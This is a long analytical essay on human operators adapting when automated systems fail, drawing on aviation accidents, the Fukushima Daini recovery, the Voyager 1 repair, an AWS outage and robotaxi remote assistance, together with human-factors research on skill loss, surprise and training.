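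More recent statements from NASA don't settle how often operators prevent harm by adapting. In *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), NASA's Human Contributions to Safety team writes that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time taking actions that create good safety outcomes. That is probably true, but it covers all careful flying, most of which requires no change of process model. ALPA, the pilots' union, published the article and has an interest in the answer.

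### Following a checklist or revising a model

Leveson's argument depends on what people do when a design assumption fails. A pilot who follows the checklist for a failed pump may well prevent an accident, but the designers foresaw that failure and wrote down the response, so an engineer could in principle program the same steps. Even many recoveries of this kind are weak evidence that a person is needed.

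| What the operator does | Example | What the records show about how often |
|---|---|---|
| Applies a known procedure | Runs the checklist for a failed pump | Most malfunctions, but no exact count |
| Revises a parameter | Starts the descent earlier because the tailwind is stronger than forecast | Apparently routine, but known mainly from interviews and surveys |
| Revises the structure of the model | Works out that a sensor the computer trusts is faulty | Rare, and known only from individual cases |

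The sources don't support a percentage for any of the three rows. PARC/CAST writes that pilots regularly manage malfunctions using procedures and checklists written for them. It says that pilots rarely face a malfunction with no checklist, or several failures that require several checklists at once. One of its examples is a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 that pitched up unexpectedly near Perth in 2005. A software flaw had allowed the aircraft's computers to use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the crew's manuals had no instructions for this situation. Airlines and manufacturers told the group that failures without a procedure may be becoming more common, as aircraft systems grow more connected and harder to test in every combination.

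*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, is the closest thing to a collection of structural revisions. It analyses 14 accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. Beyond flying skilfully, some crews adapted an existing rule to circumstances it didn't quite fit, and some worked out a solution to a new problem by trial and error. The second response is close to structural revision, though it also includes finding a new way to act when the cause is already clear.

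At least five of the 14 accidents happened between 2007 and 2016, the period Holbrook's table covers. Five rescues in 244 million departures is a minimum, because Sarter and colleagues chose instructive cases and did not try to find them all. They left out the 2009 landing on the Hudson River, for example. Even so, well-documented rescues are very few compared with the 48.8 million flights that had a malfunction. Nobody knows how many of those flights involved less dramatic revisions, and Sarter and colleagues call for data on how crews adapt in daily operations.

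A case chosen because it ended well can also include a serious mistake. Air Transat flight 236, one of the 14, developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic in 2001. The crew noticed one wing getting lighter and fed it fuel from the other side, which sent that fuel towards the leak. Both engines stopped, but the pilots glided to the Azores and all 306 people on board survived. A researcher could reasonably count this flight as either a human error or a human recovery.

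### Qantas flight 32

Another of the 14 had a similar fuel problem. Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in one of its four engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe, which had cracked and leaked oil, starting a fire inside the engine. Pieces of the disc tore through the left wing, cutting wires and puncturing fuel tanks.

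The A380 has a central monitoring system that lists faults and displays a procedure for each. This works well when one system fails, or when a few fail for a reason the designers considered. On this flight, the crew faced dozens of messages about the engines, hydraulics, electrics, brakes, flight controls and fuel. The monitoring system treated these mostly as separate faults and had no procedure for a wing with holes through it. Even with five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there for a routine check of the captain, the crew needed about 50 minutes to work through the messages while the aircraft circled.

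Most of what they did in that time was to follow procedures. They departed from them over the fuel. Messages warned that the wings were out of balance, for which the usual remedy is to move fuel from one tank to another. That remedy assumes that the pipes work and that the receiving tank will hold the fuel. In terms of a simple balance,

change in a tank's fuel = fuel transferred in − fuel burned − fuel leaked

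and the remedy is safe only if the last term is zero. One of the pilots had gone back into the cabin and seen fuel streaming from the left wing. The crew decided that they couldn't trust the fuel system and left the imbalance alone.

This was a modest structural revision. Every pilot knows that tanks can leak, but the messages did not indicate a leak, so the crew had to add it to their picture of the aircraft. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described a bigger change in his thinking. He stopped trying to track everything that had failed, asked what still worked, and used that to build a mental picture of a simpler aircraft that he knew how to fly.

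To land, the crew had to revise a parameter. They entered the failures and a wet runway into the program that calculates landing distance, and it found no solution. The runway was dry, and when they corrected that entry, the program calculated that the aircraft could stop with 100 metres to spare on a runway 4 kilometres long. They tested how the damaged aircraft handled at lower speeds before committing to the approach. It landed about 50 tonnes over its normal maximum weight and stopped roughly 150 metres from the end.

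One engine would not shut down, and fuel was pooling near very hot brakes. The crew judged that passengers were safer on board, with fire trucks standing by, than sliding down into fuel beside a running engine. Nobody was hurt. Firefighters took about three hours to stop the engine with water.

The pilots don't deserve all the credit for this, because the flight computers kept the aircraft controllable throughout, even in a degraded mode. A machine that carried out every displayed procedure would presumably have tried to move the fuel, but nobody knows whether that would have caused a crash. The Bureau recommended that regulators use evidence from the damage to improve their guidance on engine bursts, so that future designers would start from a better model.

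### Fukushima Daini

Fukushima Daini is about 12 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, the nuclear plant that melted down in March 2011. TEPCO ran both plants. Daini's four reactors were all operating when the earthquake struck on 11 March, and all shut down automatically. TEPCO had assumed a tsunami of about 5 metres there, but the actual tsunami flooded the area by the shore to around 7 metres and swamped the buildings housing the seawater cooling equipment.

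One outside power line survived, so the operators kept their instruments and could still pump water into the reactors, partly with a backup method that TEPCO had prepared for severe accidents. But three of the four reactors had lost the systems that removed their heat. A day after shutdown, a reactor of this size still gives off roughly 15 megawatts of heat, enough to boil away about 25 tonnes of water an hour. The heat was collecting in a large pool inside each containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. By the morning of 12 March, the pools in all three units had passed 100 °C. The operators got the vents ready in case rising pressure forced them to release steam into the air.

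The designers had given each reactor more than one cooling loop, so that if one failed another could take over. This works only if no single event can disable them all. At Unit 3 one loop survived, and that reactor was cold by midday on 12 March. At Units 1, 2 and 4 the water had disabled every loop.

The site superintendent, Naohiro Masuda, sent teams to the shore to find out which pumps and motors they could save. His staff then designed a power supply that was not in the plant's drawings. They would run temporary cable to the pumps they could get working, drawing power from mobile generators and from a waste-processing building farther inland that still had electricity. Replacement motors came by military aircraft and by road. About 200 people laid some 9 kilometres of heavy cable, mostly by hand, while aftershocks continued. They had planned to restore Unit 2 first, but switched to Unit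 1 when they saw pressure rising fastest there.

Changing the order of the units was a parameter revision, since new readings altered the estimate of how long each reactor had. Running the cable was a structural revision, but a different kind from the one people at Moerdijk would have had to make. Masuda's staff understood what was happening in the reactors and knew they had to move the heat to the sea. They added a new way of acting on the process to their model, which was to power the pumps from a building that had electricity but had never been wired to them.

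Cooling at Unit 1 restarted at 1.24 a.m. on 14 March, about 58 hours after the flood, and all the reactors were cold by the following morning. No controller installed at the plant could have restored cooling, because the work was largely inspecting wrecked rooms and carrying cable. The recovery also depended on the surviving power line. Crews at Daiichi improvised too, but they had no such line and could not save three of their reactors.

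## When do operators fail to adapt, and what helps them?

The crews of Qantas flight 32 and Fukushima Daini had time to think and knew their machines well. Operators of automated systems often have neither advantage when something goes wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that automating a process leaves the operator with a job that only someone already controlling it could do. The operator has to notice the fault, work out its cause and perhaps take over by hand. Operators usually take over when the process is misbehaving, so they need more skill than in normal running, but they have had less practice.

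### Watching a machine that rarely fails

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving round a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, but still caught most of them. Bainbridge therefore overstated such findings when she concluded that it is impossible for anyone, however motivated, to keep an effective watch for more than half an hour on a display where very little happens. But Mackworth's signals were far more frequent than faults in a reliable machine. An airline pilot who flies 620 hours a year would meet a fault that occurs once in 10,000 hours about once every 16 years.

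Pilots' thoughts wander when a machine is flying. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on, 12 per cent when they steered by hand with a flight director (an instrument that shows which way to steer), and 7 per cent when they flew by hand without it.

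Bainbridge proposed having an alarm system do the monitoring, though she saw that someone must then notice when the alarms stop working. Adding more alarms soon confuses people, as the Qantas crew found when dozens of messages arrived together. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge rejected staging extra failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine. Airport security avoids this problem by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans, which tests screeners without making them distrust the scanner. A cockpit has no obvious equivalent, since a pilot might respond to a fake fault by doing something dangerous.

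### A picture that takes time to build

An operator who notices a fault still needs an up-to-date process model to deal with it. According to Bainbridge, people who control a plant by hand know the latest readings and have also worked out what the process is likely to do next and what they will do about it. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this understanding, but a supervisor who has to take over within a minute must act without it.

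Operators who passively follow an automated system can struggle to take over when it fails, which psychologists call the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system either gave advice or made the decisions. People who had used the fully automated version understood the situation less well and took longer to decide once the system failed.

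In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled 18 experiments on the effects of automating more of a task. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people knew less about what was happening and coped worse when the automation failed. The harm was greatest when the automation went beyond supplying information to selecting or carrying out actions.

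Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning then looked for the same trade-off among licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator, and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of their prediction. The laboratory and simulator results could both be right. Laboratory volunteers know only what the session has taught them, while licensed operators have years of experience with the plant and may lose little by handing over a task for an hour. But simulator studies with professional crews are usually small, so they can easily miss a real effect. We therefore can't assume that the laboratory figures apply to a control room, or that experienced crews are immune.

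Automation can also leave people more time to think. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply in abnormal weather, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with it. When the aircraft itself had an emergency, they planned more deeply, perhaps because they didn't also have to steer.

The usual remedy, which has some direct support, is to have operators control the process by hand from time to time. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman and colleagues briefly returned an automated task to manual control in the middle of a laboratory session, and participants caught more of the automation's failures afterwards. Kessel and Wickens similarly found that practice at controlling a system helps people who later have to monitor it. Neither result shows how often a plant operator would need to take manual control.

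Designers can also give people more time to take over. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers to find lessons for office automation from cockpits and control rooms. People took longer to resume control when they were doing several things at once, and also when they felt no time pressure. The delay without time pressure may be useful if people spend it finding out what the process is doing.

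### Skills that last and skills that fade

Bainbridge wanted operators to control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, partly to preserve their skill. Some operators evidently wanted manual control too. She knew of a plant where the managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Bainbridge expected manual skill to fade first in the fine details of gain (how strongly an operator responds to an error) and timing. A rusty operator who takes over may overcorrect and make the process oscillate, as the crossover model predicts for a pilot whose gain is too high. The operator then can't easily tell whether the oscillation comes from the fault or from their own corrections.

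Casner and colleagues found less of this than she feared. While following a programmed arrival route, their 16 pilots strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude once in 48 assignments with the autopilot on, and five times in 48 when flying by hand without the flight director. That is some loss of skill, but only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way. In an experiment published in 1971, people who stopped flying for four months showed much the same pattern, keeping their hand-eye skills but losing much of their grasp of procedures.

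The 747 pilots did much worse at keeping track of where they were. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer, which normally steers the aircraft from point to point, and had the pilots navigate by radio beacons. All but one could still tune the equipment. But seven of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, three descended below the minimum permitted height, and only one completed the exercise without a significant error. They struggled mainly with checking the chart, working out where they were and deciding what came next, which the computer usually did for them.

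The researchers then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly turning off the warnings that would have announced them.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
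| All airspeed readings false | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Almost everyone noticed that something was wrong, so detection was not the main problem. Even identifying the fault didn't always prevent its consequences. When the airspeed reading was false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at most twice, while the other half set it off between four and 13 times.

Another common remedy is to give operators independent displays to check the automation against. Bainbridge endorsed a proposal to wire the main process instruments directly to their sensors and use computer displays only for detail. In the altimeter test, the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. All five pilots who didn't look at them left their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who looked. Even if looking made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Operators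 need an independent display to catch a false reading, but they also have to check it soon enough and act on what it shows.

Casner and colleagues link the lost skills to mind wandering. Pilots whose minds wandered more across the whole session set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. With only 16 pilots, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The researchers suggest that pilots keep their skills if they actively follow what the computer is doing, and lose them if they daydream. But a pilot who finds diagnosis hard might also be more inclined to daydream. The experiment showed which skills were weak, but the claim that automation weakened them is an inference, because there was no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation.

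A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors at four Polish centres began using AI in some examinations to spot growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so different patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. Still, the doctors were experienced specialists, and the fall appeared within about three months.

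More practice helps only if it is the right kind. In Casner's study, pilots who said their airline training included puzzling instrument readings handled the three faults no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that the training repeats a few familiar failures.

### Faults that the automation hides

In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 slowly lost power from its outer right engine over the Pacific. The autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew regained control, and it was badly damaged.

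A simple balance shows why the crew got so little warning:

visible deviation = push from the fault − autopilot's correction

Suppose the push grows by one unit a minute and the autopilot can supply up to 30 units of correction. The aircraft flies straight for half an hour. Then the autopilot reaches its limit and the aircraft begins to roll. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot at that point has to supply all 30 units at once. An alert set at 10 units of correction would have warned the crew 20 minutes before the roll began.

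Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, used this accident to answer the critics of automation. He argued that the problem was poor feedback, and supported this with a thought experiment in which a captain hands control to the autopilot on one flight and to the first officer on another. To the captain, both flights are automated. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would say so, and the captain would look for the reason.

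Another of Norman's cases comes from a report that an airline crew filed in 1987. Their plane had a serious fuel leak, and the autopilot was holding the wings level against a growing imbalance of fuel. The flight engineer remarked that one tank was emptying although he was feeding the engines from another. He didn't know why, but his remark led the captain to notice that the control wheel had turned to the right.

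The turned wheel had been in plain view, but nobody had registered it. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a simulator, the flight engineer still missed the wheel, even though he had read the report. Feedback therefore has to attract attention at the right moment, and Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to build automation that did this without distracting people with constant comments. He thought any competent programmer could write an alert for excessive wheel movement or for this fuel leak. The difficulty was that the next fault would involve a different system and a slightly different anomaly.

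Norman and Bainbridge disagree less than his title implies. She too warned that automatic control can camouflage a failure, and she wanted automatic systems to detect unusual corrections and to fail obviously. His account explains hidden faults better, but it explains less about the pilots who lost their place when navigating by beacon, since their charts and instruments gave them the information they needed. Better feedback would have helped those pilots at the time, but it would not have restored the habit of working out the next step.

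There is some evidence for Norman's remedy. Vu and colleagues cite a study of nuclear plant automation in which operators supervised better when displays showed which automatic components were running and how they interacted. Norman's harder problem was how a system could comment on a fault that nobody had listed. That may be easier to solve now than in 1989, because AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. But high scores on games don't show that such a system would alert a crew at a useful moment and otherwise leave them alone.

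### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without consistent speed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft against stalling.

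The airspeed readings were false for less than a minute. The crew needed to do little more than keep the nose and the engine power roughly where they were. Crews on other A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings in the same way and flown on safely. On flight 447, the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed nearly 3,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that the air was meeting the wings at too steep an angle for them to hold the aircraft up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down, but he mostly held the nose up. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot had disconnected, killing everyone on board.

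French investigators concluded in 2012 that the crew never understood they had stalled, even though a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying said he had the impression they were going at a crazy speed, and he extended the speed brakes. Rushing air and a shaking airframe can accompany both excessive speed and a stall, so what he heard and felt could have fitted his false model of a plane flying too fast.

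The stall warning then gave the pilot misleading feedback. The system rejected readings from the sensors that measure the angle of the airflow whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because its designers considered those readings invalid at such low speeds and assumed that an airliner in flight would never be that slow. As a result, the warning stopped deep in the stall. It started again when the pilot lowered the nose and the speed rose, and stopped when he pulled back. Anyone who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that pulling back was right.

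The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute with its nose up, and he had not seen what led to this. He had under three minutes to build a process model from displays that made little sense together. The cockpit had no instrument that directly showed the angle of the airflow, and the investigators recommended that regulators consider requiring one. They also asked for more training in manual flying and in dealing with surprise.

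The third fault in Casner and colleagues' study resembled this one, and 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But they were being tested in a simulator, so they were probably half-expecting trouble.

### Surprise and the first explanation

Operators respond better to trouble when they expect it. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an earlier experiment by Casner and two airline pilots, in which 18 Boeing 747 pilots faced emergencies in a simulator. All responded correctly when the emergencies unfolded as they did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

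Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, isolated the effect of surprise more carefully. They taught 20 airline pilots a standard stall recovery, then gave each pilot the same stall twice. The pilots knew about the stall in advance in one run. In the other, the researchers had told them this part of the session was about illusions of movement, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles just as the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

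| | Expected | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Started by pushing the nose down, as taught | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |

All 20 pilots recovered in both runs, but 14 met fewer of the four criteria for a correct recovery when surprised than when prepared, and none met more. Some of the delay came from looking away, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of surprise. Surprise made the pilots clumsier at applying a rule they had just practised, which is a milder failure than never finding the right rule.

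According to Landman and colleagues, adapting is difficult because a surprised person has to replace one "frame", or way of understanding the situation, with another. People who have settled on the wrong explanation are often slow to do this. In 1984 David Woods reported on 23 experienced nuclear crews in 99 runs of simulated emergencies. The crews caught about half of their slips in carrying out actions, but none of their mistakes about what state the plant was in. Only someone from outside who took a fresh look corrected those mistakes. This suggests bringing in someone who hasn't yet formed an opinion. The captain of flight 447 was such a person, but he arrived with too little time and faced confusing displays.

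A crew can also protect itself with tests that are harmless whatever the result. When the flight engineer in Norman's case noticed the odd fuel reading, the captain sent him to look at the wing through a cabin window and told the first officer to disconnect the autopilot and see whether the aircraft rolled. Neither test committed the crew to an explanation, and together they confirmed a leak. Rasmussen recommended reversible actions, which protect a crew in a similar way.

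The reasoning behind both remedies is sound, but the evidence for them consists mostly of individual incidents. Bainbridge mentions a finding that people controlling by hand often correct their own errors within seconds because they see the results, but make similar errors when setting up automatic equipment, where they get no such feedback. An "undo" button doesn't help much if the operator hasn't noticed the mistake.

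### Practising the unexpected

Airlines have traditionally trained and tested pilots on emergencies that the pilots know are coming. In 2018, Dutch researchers compared this with less predictable training. Twenty airline pilots learned to handle engine and rudder failures in a simulated propeller aircraft that most of them didn't know well. The instructor told ten of them in advance what would fail, and they practised the same failure several times in a row. The other ten did the same number of runs, but the failures came in mixed order, in different winds and at different moments, and the instructor explained each one only after the first attempt.

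All the pilots then faced a new combination of problems, in which one engine lost most of its power during take-off and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with the unpredictable training landed on the runway. Of the other ten, two landed on the runway and four lost control in the air.

This is a large effect for about half an hour of practice, and it is the best evidence for any of the training remedies. But the researchers also gave both groups a surprise unrelated to their practice, an airspeed indicator that gradually read too low. The pilots with unpredictable training identified it in about 118 seconds on average and the others in about 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The training seems to have taught pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, which they could apply to a new case, but it did not clearly make them better at handling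 surprises in general. For Leveson's argument, this means good training widens the set of faults people can handle but may not help much with an entirely new kind of fault. The test also directly followed the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts.

A simulator also lets people explore dangerous conditions safely. Landman (2023) let one group of pilots bring on a stall themselves and feel it develop, while another group began each stall with the simulator paused and had to recover as soon as it restarted. In a surprise test, the first group pushed the nose down less aggressively but felt under more time pressure. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Landman concludes that experiencing the whole development of a stall helps, even if it means departing from procedure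 during training, but the results are too mixed to confirm this.

Airlines also teach short routines for calming down and assessing the situation after a shock. *Recovery from startle and surprise* surveyed 239 airline pilots about one they use in service, the "Reset Method". Researchers had previously tested such methods only in simulators. A survey can show whether pilots find the routine useful, but not whether it changes what happens in an emergency.

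Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed the research for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, and judged that it did not permit a formal meta-analysis. They also argue that aircraft now have too many possible states for designers to write a checklist for each, and that pilots can't train for every novel event. Bainbridge had reached a similar view in 1983. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence, and wanted trainers to use unfamiliar faults and teach general strategies for solving problems with whatever information is available.

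### Displays that show the physical limits

Ecological interfaces apply the same idea to displays. Vicente and Rasmussen proposed them to help operators handle events that designers didn't foresee. An ordinary display of a storage tank shows the level and the two flows as separate numbers. An ecological one might draw them as a single shape that looks right only while the level's rate of change matches the difference between inflow and outflow. A leak, a stuck valve or a bad sensor would each distort the shape, even if nobody had designed an alarm for that fault.

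In experiments with a small simulated water system in the 1990s, people generally diagnosed faults better with such displays. Catherine Burns and colleagues, including Jamieson and Skraaning, later tested them with licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear simulator. In 2008 they reported that operators understood the situation better with the displays, mainly in scenarios that the plant's designers had not planned for. These cases matter most to Leveson's argument. But understanding a situation is only part of handling it, and we lack records from working plants that would show fewer accidents with these displays.

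Bainbridge raised two doubts about sophisticated displays that still apply. A display that is ideal for normal running can hide the start of an abnormal condition. And people remember information better when they have had to think about it, so operators whose display makes everything obvious may learn less about the process. They would then be worse off if the display failed, or if a fault lay in something it didn't show. Bainbridge offered this as speculation, and testing it would require a long trial that removed the display without warning.

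### When the shortcut becomes normal

The failures described so far happen during unusual events. Small changes in how operators work on ordinary days can also leave them unable to respond, as when Therac-25 operators stopped reading the settings they were confirming.

Another of Norman's cases involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft was approaching an airport on Cape Cod, Massachusetts, when the first officer told the captain that they were too low. The captain, who was also the airline's president and had recently hired the first officer, didn't answer. He rarely answered such calls, although the rules required it, and he often flew low. The aircraft crashed, seriously injuring the first officer and six passengers. The captain died. He had apparently become incapacitated during the approach and may have died of a heart attack before the crash.

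Each of the captain's habits had presumably done no harm on earlier flights, but together they made his approach look like one of his normal ones even though he was dying. The required reply acknowledged a message and also showed that the captain was conscious. Nobody would have noticed that this check was missing until they needed it.

A dangerous shortcut and a useful adaptation can look the same to an outsider. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes anaesthetists who received a new system for monitoring patients during heart surgery. Its standard display didn't let them follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so before every operation they went through a long series of steps to relabel and rearrange it. They came to call this the "normal" screen. The staff were finishing the design, in Rasmussen's sense, and forcing them back to the supplied settings would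 have made patients less safe.

Hollnagel and Dekker therefore oppose enforcing compliance for its own sake. They want managers to find out why work differs from the plan and keep the variation within acceptable limits. Leveson similarly advises monitoring the gap between practice and procedure, but puts more weight on analysing the hazards first. This approach requires someone to know what the acceptable limits are, and anyone judging by results would have thought the Cape Cod captain's habits acceptable. The evidence for it is also thin, because organisations that monitor their own practice usually change several other things at once, so it is hard to tell what the monitoring achieved.

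Many airlines now use a narrower remedy for the Cape Cod problem, telling a pilot to take control if the other pilot fails to respond properly to two calls in a row. United Airlines ran simulated approaches in which the captain pretended to become incapacitated without any obvious sign. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew members took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem. The two-call rule gives a junior first officer a definite moment to act, but it works only in a cockpit where captains normally answer calls.

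## Must the person who adapts be in the control room?

By Leveson's argument, somebody must revise a process model when a design assumption fails, but that person doesn't always have to be at the controls. The captain of flight 447 had under three minutes to work out what his aircraft was doing, while the engineers who repaired the Voyager 1 space probe in 2024 took five months and worked from 24 billion kilometres away.

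### Three places to revise a model

A person at the controls, such as a pilot or a plant operator, can act at once and may see, hear or feel things that no sensor reports, such as the fuel streaming from the wing of Qantas flight 32. A person at a remote desk has only the information that the system transmits, but can help many machines in turn. An engineering team that changes the software usually takes longest, but it can study records and drawings, test a change before using it, and correct every copy of the machine.

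People helping from elsewhere face obstacles besides distance. In Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*, the safety researcher Gunhild Sætren argues that human control requires real authority, awareness of the situation, time and a genuine ability to intervene. Her list resembles Rasmussen's three conditions, with authority added.

### How a safe state buys time

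Wherever the person is, they have to finish before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a flooded underpass 60 metres ahead, and its software classifies the water as wet road. The car will reach the water in 4.3 seconds. A person in the driver's seat who reacts within 1.5 seconds and brakes hard for another 2.3 seconds stops the car with about 20 metres to spare. A remote worker who needs 30 seconds to open the video and understand the scene would be too late, as would engineers who need three days to write and test a software change.

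Now suppose the car can enter a safe state, a condition it can stay in without harm while someone works out what is wrong. The times below are illustrative.

| Where the car is | Time until harm | Who can help in time |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the water at 50 km/h | 4.3 seconds | A person in the car |
| Stopped in a quiet side street | 2 hours | A person in the car or at a remote desk |
| Parked at the depot | Weeks | Any of them, including the engineers |

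A safe state splits the time condition in two:

time to detect + time to enter the safe state < time until harm

time to diagnose + time to act < time the safe state lasts

Diagnosis is often the slowest step, and it now falls under the second condition, so the people who do it can work elsewhere. But the machine, or someone beside it, still has to meet the first condition. If the software detects nothing odd about the water, the car doesn't stop and the remote worker never gets a chance to help.

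### Repairing Voyager 1 from Earth

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is the most distant spacecraft in history. On 14 November 2023 it stopped sending readable data, although controllers could tell it was still receiving commands and otherwise working normally. A radio signal took 22.5 hours to reach it, according to NASA (2024), so engineers waited 45 hours to see the result of any command.

In early March they sent a command that prompted the onboard computer that packages the spacecraft's data to transmit the contents of its memory. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that about 3 per cent of that memory was corrupted, and that the team suspected a single failed chip. A particle from space might have hit the chip, or the chip might have worn out after 46 years. The engineers couldn't tell which, but they didn't need to know to work around the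 fault.

Because they couldn't repair the chip, they decided to move the affected code elsewhere in memory. No single space was large enough, so they divided the code into sections, adjusted the sections to still work together, and updated references to the old locations. On 18 April they sent the section that packages engineering data, and two days later they learned that it worked.

The episode lasted 158 days, enough time for at most 84 commands if the engineers waited for each reply before sending the next. They could work this slowly because they were losing data but the spacecraft was not in danger. The radio link also still worked, and they could fix the fault by changing software. At Fukushima Daini, by contrast, people had to be on site to lay the cable.

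### When Amazon's automation could not repair itself

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and databases to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, its DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia became unreachable. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to software that manages DNS records, which link a service's name to its network addresses. One program, the Planner, regularly produced a new list of addresses for the service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently put the latest list into effect, so that the system would keep working if one copy failed.

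An Enactor checked that its list was newer than the current one before it started, but didn't check again. That night one Enactor ran unusually slowly, and the following happened:

1. A second Enactor put a much newer list into effect and began deleting old ones.
2. The slow Enactor, relying on its outdated check, replaced the new list with its old one.
3. The second Enactor deleted that old list, which was now the one in use.

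This left the service with no addresses and the records in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another list, so people had to step in. They identified the problem in 50 minutes and restored the records after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Along the way they had to repair some internal tools that the outage had disabled.

Another problem appeared after the database was restored. A program that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a "lease" on each one every few minutes, and many leases had expired during the outage. The program tried to renew them all, but this took so long that renewals timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, the engineers limited incoming work and restarted selected machines to clear the queues. All the leases were back about three hours after the database recovered.

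Later that morning, automatic health checks began taking working equipment out of service because new servers were joining before their network settings had arrived. The engineers switched off the automatic response. The disruption ended after about 14 and a half hours.

These engineers worked through software, so they did not need to be near the servers. But the system had no safe state in which customers could wait without loss, and the harm began within moments. The engineers were too late to prevent it, but they could limit how long it lasted. AWS also disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct them, because they had the same flaw everywhere.

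### What a robotaxi's remote assistants can do

Waymo runs taxis without drivers. When its software is uncertain how to proceed, it asks a remote assistance agent for information or advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) stresses that the agents neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously, and that the software can reject their suggestions. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that, as an exception, some American staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 3 km/h, but Waymo said they had done so only in training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 16 km/h, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which surveyed seven companies.

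The car can reject advice, which protects passengers from an agent who is looking at an outdated picture. But an agent with the better process model can't always correct the car, much as the brake lock at Warsaw overrode the pilots' commands. The protection is also incomplete. The senator's office cites a federal investigation in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information.

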